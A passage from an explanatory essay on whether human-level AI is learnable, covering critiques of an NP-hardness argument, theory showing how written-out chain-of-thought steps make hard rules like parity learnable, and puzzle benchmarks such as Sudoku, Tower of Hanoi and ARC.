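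Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. A future proof might connect human behaviour to a hard problem. For now, we can learn little about human thinking from the Ingenia Theorem that we didn't already know from earlier hardness results.

### How the authors have used the theorem since

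The paper calls human-level AI "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades. Van Rooij has made a stronger claim in public, describing it as impossible because there would never be enough computing power, according to the trade magazine Computable.

In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as settled and don't address Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. Even a correct proof of NP-hardness couldn't support that forecast, because it would concern how the required computation grows as situations get longer and wouldn't give a running time for situations of any particular length.

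Van Rooij and Guest also use the theorem to warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, as theories of the mind or as substitutes for human participants in experiments. Some of their reasons don't depend on the theorem. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, but a tide table isn't a theory of the tides. A language model could likewise predict what people do without explaining why. Their stronger claim, that AI systems can't predict human performance across all domains, does depend on the theorem. So does their claim that machine learning can't automate the creation of psychological theories, which also relies on a related 2021 result.

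### Five kinds of doubt

Unlike most sceptics, van Rooij and colleagues offered a formal proof, which made it possible to find the gap in it. Guerzhoy tried to state other well-known objections to language models with similar precision and sorted them by the kind of limit they involve.

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No ordinary computer can produce it, however long it runs | Roger Penrose |
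| Intractable | A computer could produce it, but only at an impossible cost | Jerry Fodor |
| Unlearnable | An efficient program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun, van Rooij and colleagues |
| Unrepresentable | No setting of a language model's parameters produces it | Gary Marcus |
| Category error | It isn't a computation at all | Noam Chomsky, on moral thinking |

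Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that the mind does something no standard computer can do. The theorems imply that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

Fodor's argument concerns the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. Solving it exactly is intractable in general, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always do so. Guerzhoy therefore counts this as an argument that human-level language *may* be intractable.

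LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. Large enough networks can represent almost any function, so Guerzhoy thinks the question is whether a network can learn such a model from text, not whether it could contain one.

Many objections fit more than one row. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models can't reason with symbols. This could mean that no setting of their parameters would let them, or that it would take too much computation. The octopus argument is partly a claim about what a learner can get from words alone and partly a claim that predicting words is the wrong kind of activity to produce meaning.

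The evidence needed to refute a claimed limit depends on the kind of limit. A single working network, even one wired by hand, would refute the claim that networks can't represent an ability, but a hand-wired network wouldn't show that they can learn it.

Guerzhoy's "unlearnable" category is too broad for some purposes, because it covers both a shortage of examples and a search that needs too much computation. Van Rooij and colleagues mention both the time and the number of samples that Ingenia would need, but Hirahara's problem is hard because of the time needed to solve it.

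### Evolution did it

Guerzhoy also has a more general argument against claims that human-level language is intractable, which usually assume that P ≠ NP. He argues that if physical processes alone produced people who can speak, and producing such beings is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, and we are here to notice only because it did. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP, as a few people do, than to believe that such an unlikely event happened.

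This is a good reason to doubt that minds are beyond the reach of any feasible physical process. But Guerzhoy leaves out a third possibility, that a problem can be intractable in general while a particular case is small or easy enough to solve, as when a delivery firm plans a good route. Evolution solved one case, using an entire planet and billions of years. Guerzhoy himself insists on distinguishing a general problem from a particular case when he criticises the Ingenia Theorem.

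Evolution's task was also easier than Ingenia's. Any species that could talk would have counted as a success, whereas Ingenia has to match the behaviour of a species that already exists. Creating something can be much easier than reconstructing it from what it produces. For example, a computer can choose a secret key in an instant, but nobody can feasibly recover the key of a good cipher from its output.

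The argument from evolution also establishes nothing about learning from text. Natural selection favored animals that survived and reproduced in their surroundings, for hundreds of millions of years before writing existed. The people who evolved this way could count, measure and correct one another, whereas a network trained to predict their writing has to reach the same concepts in a different way.

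## Why do written-out steps make hard rules learnable?

Human writing can include the steps between a question and its answer. For example, a textbook may show the divisions used to check whether 91 is prime. The lower bounds for parity apply to learners that see only inputs and final labels, and a learner that also sees the intermediate steps can often avoid these limits.

### The lamp, with working

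In the earlier example of six-bit strings with hidden positions 2, 3 and 5, the labeler could also write down a running result after each hidden position. This result is 1 if the hidden positions so far contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number.

| String | After the first hidden position | After the second | After the third (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
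| 110001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 001111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner can now find the positions one at a time. Only the bit at position 2 matches the first result in every row. The second result differs from the first in the first, third and sixth rows, which are exactly the strings with a one at position 3. The learner finds position 5 in the same way, by comparing the third result with the second.

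If ten positions are hidden among 100, a learner that sees only the labels has 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets to choose from. If it also sees the intermediate results, each of the ten results has at most 100 candidate positions, so there are only about 1,000 candidates to check. Twenty examples are nearly always enough, because a wrong position fits 20 random strings only about once in a million.

A learner that uses only averages can do this too. The right position predicts the next result every time and any other position predicts it half the time, a difference that gradient descent can detect. The written steps also make the learner tolerant of mistakes. Suppose the writer gets a quarter of the steps wrong and carries on from each wrong result. The final labels are then right only 50.05% of the time, but the right position still predicts the next result 75% of the time. The learner can therefore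 find it from a few hundred examples, and ends up applying the rule far more accurately than the writer did.

### Easy steps add up to a hard rule

Researchers call the intermediate steps written out between a question and its answer a chain of thought. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that these steps help neural networks learn parity. The proof used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence token by token and keeps a running memory. The network had to learn the parity of a hidden set containing half of the d input bits. Its training examples gave the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the full set. With these steps, the network size, the number of examples and the number of training updates needed all grow polynomially with d. Without them, gradient descent on averaged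 data needs exponentially many updates.

They also trained transformers the size of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. A transformer trained with the steps easily learned parity on 32-bit strings, while one trained without them had learned nothing about it after more than two million updates.

The theorem covers any polynomial-time calculation, not only parity. A computer can carry out such a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, and the training examples can list the output of every gate. Each gate has only a few inputs, so each step is easy to learn. If secure codes exist, some of these calculations can't be learned efficiently from inputs and outputs alone. They become learnable when the examples include the intermediate values, which in the case of a cipher would reveal the key.

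The proof requires that each step depend on only a fixed number of earlier results, and that training use "teacher forcing", in which the network continues from the correct earlier steps rather than its own. In use, the network must continue from its own steps. Wies and colleagues show that the error rates of the steps at worst add up, so if each step goes wrong at most once in 100,000 times, a chain of 1,000 steps gives the right answer at least 99% of the time.

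Even a very weak predictor can learn from written-out steps. A linear predictor multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and picks the token with the highest total. It can't compute the parity of even two bits in a single step. But Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that linear predictors can efficiently learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of worked examples. The token picked at each step becomes an input to the next, so later steps can use earlier results.

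Malach trained a small network on long multiplication written out digit by digit. The network had no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens. The training data included three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, the network got 96.9% exactly right, when GPT-4 was getting about 5%.

The "universal" result still depends on worked examples, which in the proof come from a machine that already runs the right program. Someone must therefore have found the rule before the learner can copy its steps.

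### How much can the writer skip?

Malach defines the length complexity of a task as the number of intermediate tokens a predictor needs, and shows that a learner can use fewer of them by doing more computation. In the example with ten hidden positions, the writer might note the running result only after every second or every fifth position.

| Hidden positions per written result | Written results | Candidate sets to check |
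|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 150 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

Leaving out eight of the ten results makes the search about 150,000 times longer.

Well-chosen steps can also shorten the chain. Instead of partial parities, the writer could record whether the hidden positions contain at least 8 ones, subtract 8 from the count if they do, and then repeat both steps with 4, 2 and 1. The last answer is the parity. A linear predictor can learn each of these comparisons, and four results are enough for ten hidden positions. In general, Malach's method needs about log n results for n bits, whereas the method of Wies and colleagues needs about n.

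### Continuing from its own mistakes

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the parity result to a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, it learns the hidden set in one very large gradient update. At the start, the network attends equally to every earlier token. The two tokens that determine the next result stand out in the average over all the examples because their parity always matches that result, while the parity of other pairs matches it about half the time.

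Kim and Suzuki built much of the solution into the network before training. A fixed component computed the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which two tokens to combine at each step. The theorem therefore explains how a network can find the right inputs for an operation it already has.

Their experiments show how much depends on the training method. They used 100,000 strings of 64 bits, 32 of them hidden positions, and trained the same kind of network in four ways:

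- With only the final label to learn from, it stopped improving almost at once and stayed at chance.
- When training also scored the intermediate results but the network had to continue from its own, it got better at the steps, but its final answers never beat chance.
- With teacher forcing, it solved the task.
- It also solved the task without teacher forcing if a filter blocked later steps for as long as the earlier ones were uninformative. The network then learned one level of the calculation after another.

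In the second case, an unreliable early step made all the later steps wrong. Training on correct steps is therefore not always enough, and a learner may also need a way to detect errors in its own chain.

### The main saving is in computation

Language models apply the same network at every step, whereas Malach's proof allows a different predictor for each step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyses learners that must find one rule and apply it repeatedly. The simplest example is a linear rule that computes each new bit from the last d bits. If the training data include every computed bit, a standard method called linear programming finds such a rule quickly. If they include only the last of many computed bits, no efficient learner exists, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from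 standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting the RSA cipher.

The steps make much less difference to the number of examples needed. There are only about 2^(c·d²) such rules, where c is a constant, so a number of examples proportional to d² is enough with or without the steps. For some other kinds of rule, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the chain when the steps are missing, but grows no faster than the logarithm of that length when they are visible.

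A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, shows both effects. It moves along a tape, following a fixed table that gives an instruction for each combination of its internal state and the symbol it is reading. With 20 states and three symbols, the table has 60 entries, each with 120 possible instructions, so there are about 10¹²⁵ possible tables. By the bound for finite sets of rules, about 29,000 examples are still enough to single out one with an error of at most 1%, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a million. A learner given only the answers would have to search all those tables, but with a complete record of the steps it can copy each instruction into the table as it comes up.

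A complete record must include the machine's internal state at every step, and people rarely write down that much about their own thinking. The theorem also assumes that every step is correct and that new questions come from the same source as the training questions.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops the assumption about the source of the questions. An adversary picks each question, and the learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. If the learner sees the full chain after each answer, the worst-case number of mistakes doesn't depend on the chain's length, because the learner can find the first step where its own chain went wrong and correct its rule there. Without the chain, the number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of the length. For linear rules, the bound is proportional to d²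 in both cases. Here too, the steps make only a modest difference to how much experience the learner needs, which suggests that they help mainly by shortening the search.

### Authors who work differently

These results assume that all the steps come from one method. Human authors often reach the same answer in different ways, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, proved that this can bring the difficulty back. Suppose that two authors always give the same correct answers but use different steps, and that each answers only certain questions. Even if every example carries its author's name, there are cases in which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on new questions. (The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems even for quantum computers.)

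The learner can imitate each author on the kind of question that author answered. But it has no guarantee that the imitation works on other kinds, and it may not be able to tell which author to imitate on a new question. If it could submit two answers, one in each style, at least one would usually be right.

A learner can sometimes succeed even when writers use different methods. In the lamp example, suppose half the writers go through the hidden positions from left to right and the other half from right to left. The leftmost and rightmost hidden positions each match the first result 75% of the time, and all other positions match it half the time, so the learner can still find those two.

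The 2026 paper by Joshi and colleagues also describes two remedies. The first is to train on a small set of examples in one consistent style, which can be enough where a much larger unfiltered mixture is not. The second is to let the learner ask the examples' authors for working on questions it chooses. It can then learn efficiently, and the number of requests it makes to each author doesn't grow as it aims for higher accuracy.

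Developers already do something like the first of these. The paper gives the example of NuminaMath-CoT, a dataset that collects solutions from school exercises, mathematical olympiads and online forums, then rewrites them in a uniform step-by-step format, which the raw web text in a pretraining corpus lacks.

### What a network can do before the next token

Written steps also change what a model can carry out once it has learned a rule. A transformer with 100 layers does a lot of arithmetic within each layer, but it runs only 100 layers in sequence before producing each token. A longer question adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

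Complexity theorists describe this limit with TC0, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of simple threshold units with a fixed number of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs whether the sum passes a threshold. The number of units can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers can't grow. TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers, and also parity once the positions are known. Most researchers expect that it excludes tasks that need a long series of dependent steps, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network, but nobody has proved this.

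William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises that result and describes what changes when the model can write before it answers. Each written token becomes input for the next, so 1,000 tokens give the 100-layer network 100,000 sequential stages of work. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within TC0. If it can grow polynomially, a suitable transformer can compute anything in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

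A network with the right parameters can easily compute parity, so this limit doesn't explain why networks fail to learn it. For tasks outside TC0, the limit applies even to a network with the best possible parameters, so a model that has to answer at once may fail at a calculation it could complete by writing out the steps.

### When no small part of the question gives a hint

More room to write out steps helps a model learn only if it has guidance on what to write. Abbe and colleagues show this with a task about loops. The input lists links between 2n points, which form either one large loop or two loops of n points each. The model has to tell whether two given points lie on the same loop. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the model must consider at least n links together to get any information about the answer.

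They define a task's "globality degree" as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, give some usable information about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if this number stays fixed as the input grows. In their experiments, the training needed for the loop task rose roughly exponentially with n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed at n = 7 after 100,000 updates, although the whole network of links has only 14 points. They proved a version of this limit for a variant of the task with one loop or three, assuming randomly initialised transformers and an idealised form of gradient descent.

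In their proof, extra space for writing does not remove the barrier when training scores only the final answer. The model can do more computation, but it gets no direct training signal about which steps to write. Training on useful steps removes the barrier. If the written steps follow the loop from point to point, each new entry depends only on the current point and one link. In the lamp example, knowing nine of the ten hidden bits does not help predict the label, but with written steps the learner only has to combine the previous result with one new bit at a time.

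The format of the steps also affects whether a model can handle longer problems than those it trained on. Abbe and colleagues tested an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state. Models trained this way on additions of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers, and another format extended addition from 4 digits to 26. On parity, models trained on 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. These are real gains, but a person who understands addition can also add numbers longer than 26 digits.

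### Knowing the parts without the whole

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, found that small models needed considerable extra training to combine the parts of a method, even when their training data taught every part separately. They trained models with the design of Meta's LLaMA from scratch on four tasks and on the separate skills that each task combines.

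In one of the tasks, the last two characters of a word match the first two of another word in the list. The model has to follow these matches from word to word, but write down only the right-hand neighbour of each word it reaches. A model with 150 million parameters learned to copy, to copy in reverse and to follow the matches. To learn the combined task, it needed about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all the separate skills together. Training on the separate skills alongside the task made no significant difference. A simple search program given the skills as ready-made parts needed only one example to find the right combination.

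One practice task was almost the same as the combined task, but the model also wrote down each matching word before its neighbour. It learned this version from at most a tenth as many examples. Hiding those words seems to have caused much of the difficulty, which fits the theory of written steps. In another test, Thomm and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the hidden words partway through its layers. It learned the combined task from 300,000 examples, although the larger model had scored zero with that many.

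GPT-4 and Google's Gemini also failed on these tasks in 2024, even with worked examples in the prompt. That result is out of date for current models. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5 combined several skills to recover the ten hidden positions, but only when it could run code. The 2024 training results are still relevant to what a network learns from text that contains only questions and final answers.

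### What authors leave out

Human writing contains many of the steps these theorems require. Textbooks work through examples, proofs give reasons for each claim, and comments in code explain what the next lines do. A model that learns from many worked examples of division doesn't have to discover division from a list of numbers marked "prime" or "not prime".

However, authors write for readers who can fill in gaps. Where a proof uses the phrase "it is easy to see", the reader has to supply several steps. Skipping steps can enormously increase the search, as in the lamp example. Elementary textbooks may therefore teach a model more about a method than research papers that use it, even if the papers contain deeper results. Some procedures are also too long to write out. Dividing a 400-digit number by every possible factor could take about 10²⁰⁰ lines, so learning each step perfectly would not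 make the method practical.

Published working is also usually written by someone who already knows the answer. A chapter on the Miller–Rabin test gives the steps for testing a number and a proof that the test works. It seldom describes the ideas that failed before Gary Miller and Michael Rabin found this one, or how they decided which ideas to pursue. A model can learn from such a chapter to test numbers that no page mentions, but the chapter shows very little of how people search for a new test. Forum threads, lab notebooks and software revision histories record some false starts, and a model can also generate its own attempts for a checker to score.

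## What do puzzles show about learning rules and searching for answers?

Textbooks mostly leave out the search that led to the methods they teach. Researchers can study search directly with puzzles, because a program can generate new ones and check every answer.

In Sudoku, the rules are given and the solver has to search for the answer, so it mainly tests whether a model can carry out known rules. Each row, column and 3×3 block of the 9×9 grid must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. These rules are easy to learn, but there are 9⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10⁵², ways to fill 55 empty cells, and only one is right. ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a model can find an unknown rule from a few examples.

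### Which cell to fill first

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained transformers on 1.9 million Sudokus that a simple solver program could solve with seven standard strategies and no guessing. One network, which had to fill in the cells in order from top left to bottom right, got 58.64% of the cells right but solved only 7.2% of the puzzles. The top-left cell may depend on a long series of deductions elsewhere in the grid, and this network had to make them all before writing its first digit.

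Another network, trained on solutions written in the order the solver had filled the cells, completed 87.18% of the puzzles. Those solutions gave only positions and digits, without the reasons for each step. Five of the seven strategies only rule out digits, and the training data didn't mention those eliminations. The network still learned to track them, since Shah and colleagues could read from its internal activity which digits remained possible in each cell.

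When the solver also chose the next cell during the test, the second network filled 99.02% of cells correctly. Its mistakes therefore came mostly from choosing a cell too early. The same help improved the first network by only about three percentage points. Letting the second network keep its five most promising partial solutions, instead of one, raised the share of completed puzzles to 94.21%.

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) got a similar improvement without teaching the network an order for filling the cells. They used a masked diffusion model, which learns by predicting randomly hidden parts of a sequence from the visible parts. Such a model can fill the cells of a Sudoku in any order, so they compared three ways of choosing the next cell: at random, by the highest probability for any digit, and by the widest gap between the probabilities of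 the two most likely digits.

The last two differ when, for example, the network gives one cell a 50% probability of being 4 and a 49% probability of being 7, and gives another cell a 45% probability of being 6 and at most 10% for any other digit. Choosing by the highest probability fills the first cell, even though 4 and 7 are almost equally likely there, while choosing by the margin fills the second.

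They also tested zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with their houses, drinks and so on. Suppose that three people live in a row and each has a different drink. The orange juice drinker lives immediately to the left of the coffee drinker, and the beer drinker lives somewhere to the left of the indigo house. The drinks must then be beer, orange juice and coffee, from left to right, because the only other order that fits the first clue puts the beer drinker in the rightmost house. A puzzle with three people and three characteristics has 216 possible arrangements, and one with six of each has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

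| Method | Ordinary Sudokus | Harder Sudokus | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion model, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion model, widest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |
| Ordinary transformer taught the solver's order | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |

The Sudoku results in the first three rows all come from the same network, with 6 million parameters. It solved 7% of puzzles with one search procedure and 89% with another, so a low score can reflect a poor search procedure instead of missing knowledge. The harder Sudokus required either guessing or a strategy absent from training. Accuracy on them fell by almost half even with the best order, so the network had learned only part of what a general solver needs.

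Training a model to predict randomly hidden tokens creates some intractable problems. Kim and colleagues consider sequences that list the colours of many points and then state which pairs of points have different colours. These statements are easy to predict from left to right. If training hides the colours, however, the network has to work them out from the pairs. With five colours and roughly 13 to 16 such pairs per point, calculations from statistical physics suggest that the pairs contain information about the colours that no efficient method can extract, though nobody has fully proved this. A model that chooses its own order can avoid many of these problems when it solves a puzzle, even though its training included them.

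*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trains a small second network to choose the order. On Sudoku, this network beat random choice, the probability and margin rules, and an order based on how human experts solve puzzles.

### A small network that revises its own draft

A network can also search by repeatedly correcting a complete answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 27 million parameters that does this without pretraining on text. One of its two parts updates its internal state at every step, and the other updates less often. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduces the design to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model, with 5 to 7 million parameters in its main versions.

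The Tiny Recursive Model works with the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of numbers that serves as scratch space. It proceeds as follows:

1. The network updates the scratch space six times, using the puzzle, the current draft and the previous scratch space.
2. It uses the scratch space to revise the draft.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has revised the draft three times, which completes one improvement step.
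4. It starts the next improvement step from the new draft and scratch space, for up to 16 improvement steps in all.

Each improvement step passes through 42 layers, so 16 steps amount to 672 layers, although the network stores parameters for only two. The loop provides the long series of dependent calculations that a transformer with a fixed number of layers lacks, without written steps. Training calculates the loss after every improvement step and averages it over the cells. A draft with 70 correct cells usually scores better than one with 60, so training rewards partial progress.

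The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model each learned from 1,000 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection that Wang and colleagues assembled. A good solver program has to guess and backtrack an average of about 22 times per puzzle. On 423,000 new puzzles, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model got 55.0% right and the Tiny Recursive Model got 87.4%. An ordinary transformer with 27 million parameters, trained on the same puzzles, solved none. The language models DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, all from early 2025, also solved none.

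The figure of 1,000 puzzles is somewhat misleading. According to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), researchers turn each puzzle into 1,000 variants, so the network trains on about a million. For example, swapping every 3 with every 7 produces another valid Sudoku. The person who writes the shuffling program knows that the digits are interchangeable, and the network gets this knowledge through the variants. Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect accuracy, but for a version trained on 3.8 million different puzzles.

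Small changes in design had large effects. Doubling the number of layers while halving the updates to the scratch space lowered the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted the few training puzzles. Calculating the parameter corrections from only the last part of each cycle lowered accuracy to 56.5%. The best version for Sudoku replaced attention with fixed connections between cells, but solved none of a set of 30×30 mazes. A version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus. The loop therefore doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias that suits the problem.

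Researchers disagree about how the loop finds answers. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which a person who knows the rule would fill at once. They attribute this to the network not reliably staying at a correct answer after reaching it. They also found that drafts suddenly became correct at one critical step rather than improving evenly, and they argue that the network appears to guess until it lands on the right solution. Giving it more guesses, for instance by slightly changing the input, improved its results.

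*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that the number of wrong cells fell steadily over 16 steps in networks with a loop but stayed above 30 in networks without one. The two findings may be compatible, because if a network solves each puzzle suddenly but at a different step, the average number of wrong cells over many puzzles will still fall smoothly. There is also no agreed explanation of why the Tiny Recursive Model does better with a separate draft and scratch space. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a conjecture that the draft gives the network access to earlier steps.

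### Longer towers and larger grammars

A puzzle can also be difficult because its solution is long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, getting pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before answering. They did no better than similar models without the long chain of thought on small puzzles, but did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to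 zero. Near that point, the chains of thought also became shorter, although the models had room to write more. Including the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped.

Even a model that has learned the procedure should show some decline, because one illegal move spoils the answer. Suppose each move is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
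|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in a quadrillion |

A collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule. The shorter chains of thought are harder to explain this way.

Alex Lawsen raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The full list of moves for the largest towers was longer than the models could output, but some models could write a short program that printed it. The test also marked models wrong for not solving river puzzles that had no solution. With a boat for three and the usual restrictions on who may be left with whom, six or more pairs can't cross.

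*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested both puzzles. With the unsolvable river crossings removed, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. Eight disks require 255 moves, which fit easily within the output limit, so the limit explains only part of the original result.

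Another 2025 paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave a language model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took repeated votes on each move. The model didn't have to discover the procedure, so the experiment shows only that a suitable system can carry out a known rule for more than a million moves.

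Similar declines appear in tests that don't require long answers. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), Lin, Le Bras and colleagues found that language models became much less accurate on zebra puzzles as the number of possible arrangements grew. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues asked models whether a grammar generates a given string, which takes only a yes or a no. For example, a grammar's rules might allow S to become A followed by B, A to become "t43", and B to become "t51". This grammar generates "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43".

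The test used 200 randomly generated grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Since the grammars were new, the models couldn't have read the answers during training. A standard method solves the problem in time proportional to the number of rules and the cube of the string's length. Lengthening a string from 5 symbols to 50 therefore multiplies the work by a thousand, which is still easy for a computer.

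OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the eight models, at 70.4%, where guessing would score 50%. All eight fell to around chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. Petty and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning peaked early, at about a tenth of the allowed length, and then shrank, when it should have grown with the length of the string. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, switched from trying to derive the string to using rules of thumb, such as judging it by its length. These models could describe a correct method and often apply it to small grammars, so they failed to carry out a rule they already had.

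*RELIC* appeared in a journal in July 2026, but its tests of OpenAI's models date from April and May 2025. Newer models may do much better, and the same models might too if they could run code, as GPT-5 did in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

### Searching for the rule itself

An ARC task contains two or three pairs of coloured grids, each pair with an input and its output. The grids measure up to 30×30 cells. The solver has two attempts to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

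Here is a much simplified task, in which numbers stand for colours and slashes separate the rows. The last three columns show what each of three candidate rules would produce.

| Input | Correct output | Mirror left to right | Turn clockwise | Move two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300/000/000 | 003/000/000 | 003/000/000 | 003/000/000 | 003/000/000 |
| 300/300/000 | 003/003/000 | 003/003/000 | 033/000/000 | 003/003/000 |
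| 330/000/000 | 033/000/000 | 033/000/000 | 003/003/000 | 003/000/000 |

All three candidates fit the first pair. The second pair rules out the turn and the third rules out the move, which leaves the mirror. If the new input is 350/004/000, the answer is 053/400/000.

Suppose a program searches through sequences of 50 basic operations, such as mirroring a grid or changing one colour to another. There are 2,500 possible sequences of two operations, about 312 million of five, and about 10¹⁷ of ten. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test released in 2025, has tasks that combine several transformations, which makes this kind of search much less useful.

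"Mirror the grid unless it contains a 7" also fits all three pairs, so a solver needs a preference for simple rules too. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and colleagues, relies almost entirely on this preference. It trains a small network on a single task by looking for the shortest description of that task's grids, with no pretraining and no other data. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, it solves about 20% to 34% of the tasks in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

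### What the small looping networks learned from ARC

On public test tasks, the looping networks scored higher than an ordinary network of 27 million parameters, which solved 21.0% of ARC-AGI-1 and none of ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 40.3% and 5.0%, and the Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6% and 7.8%.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Replacing the two-part network with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered far more. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

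These revisions helped mostly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a released version of the Tiny Recursive Model, which solved 38.25% of the tasks after its first step and 40.50% after its fourth. On Sudoku, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that extra steps at test time helped considerably.

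A large part of the ARC score also came from voting. The system solves up to 1,000 variants of each task, with the colours changed or the grid rotated, converts the answers back and picks the most common one. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 29.25% to 40.00%.

The most important detail for learning concepts is that the networks see a task's example pairs only during training. Each pair has a label that identifies its task, and at test time the network receives only the new input and the label. A person sees the example pairs and the new input together. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with blank or random ones, accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

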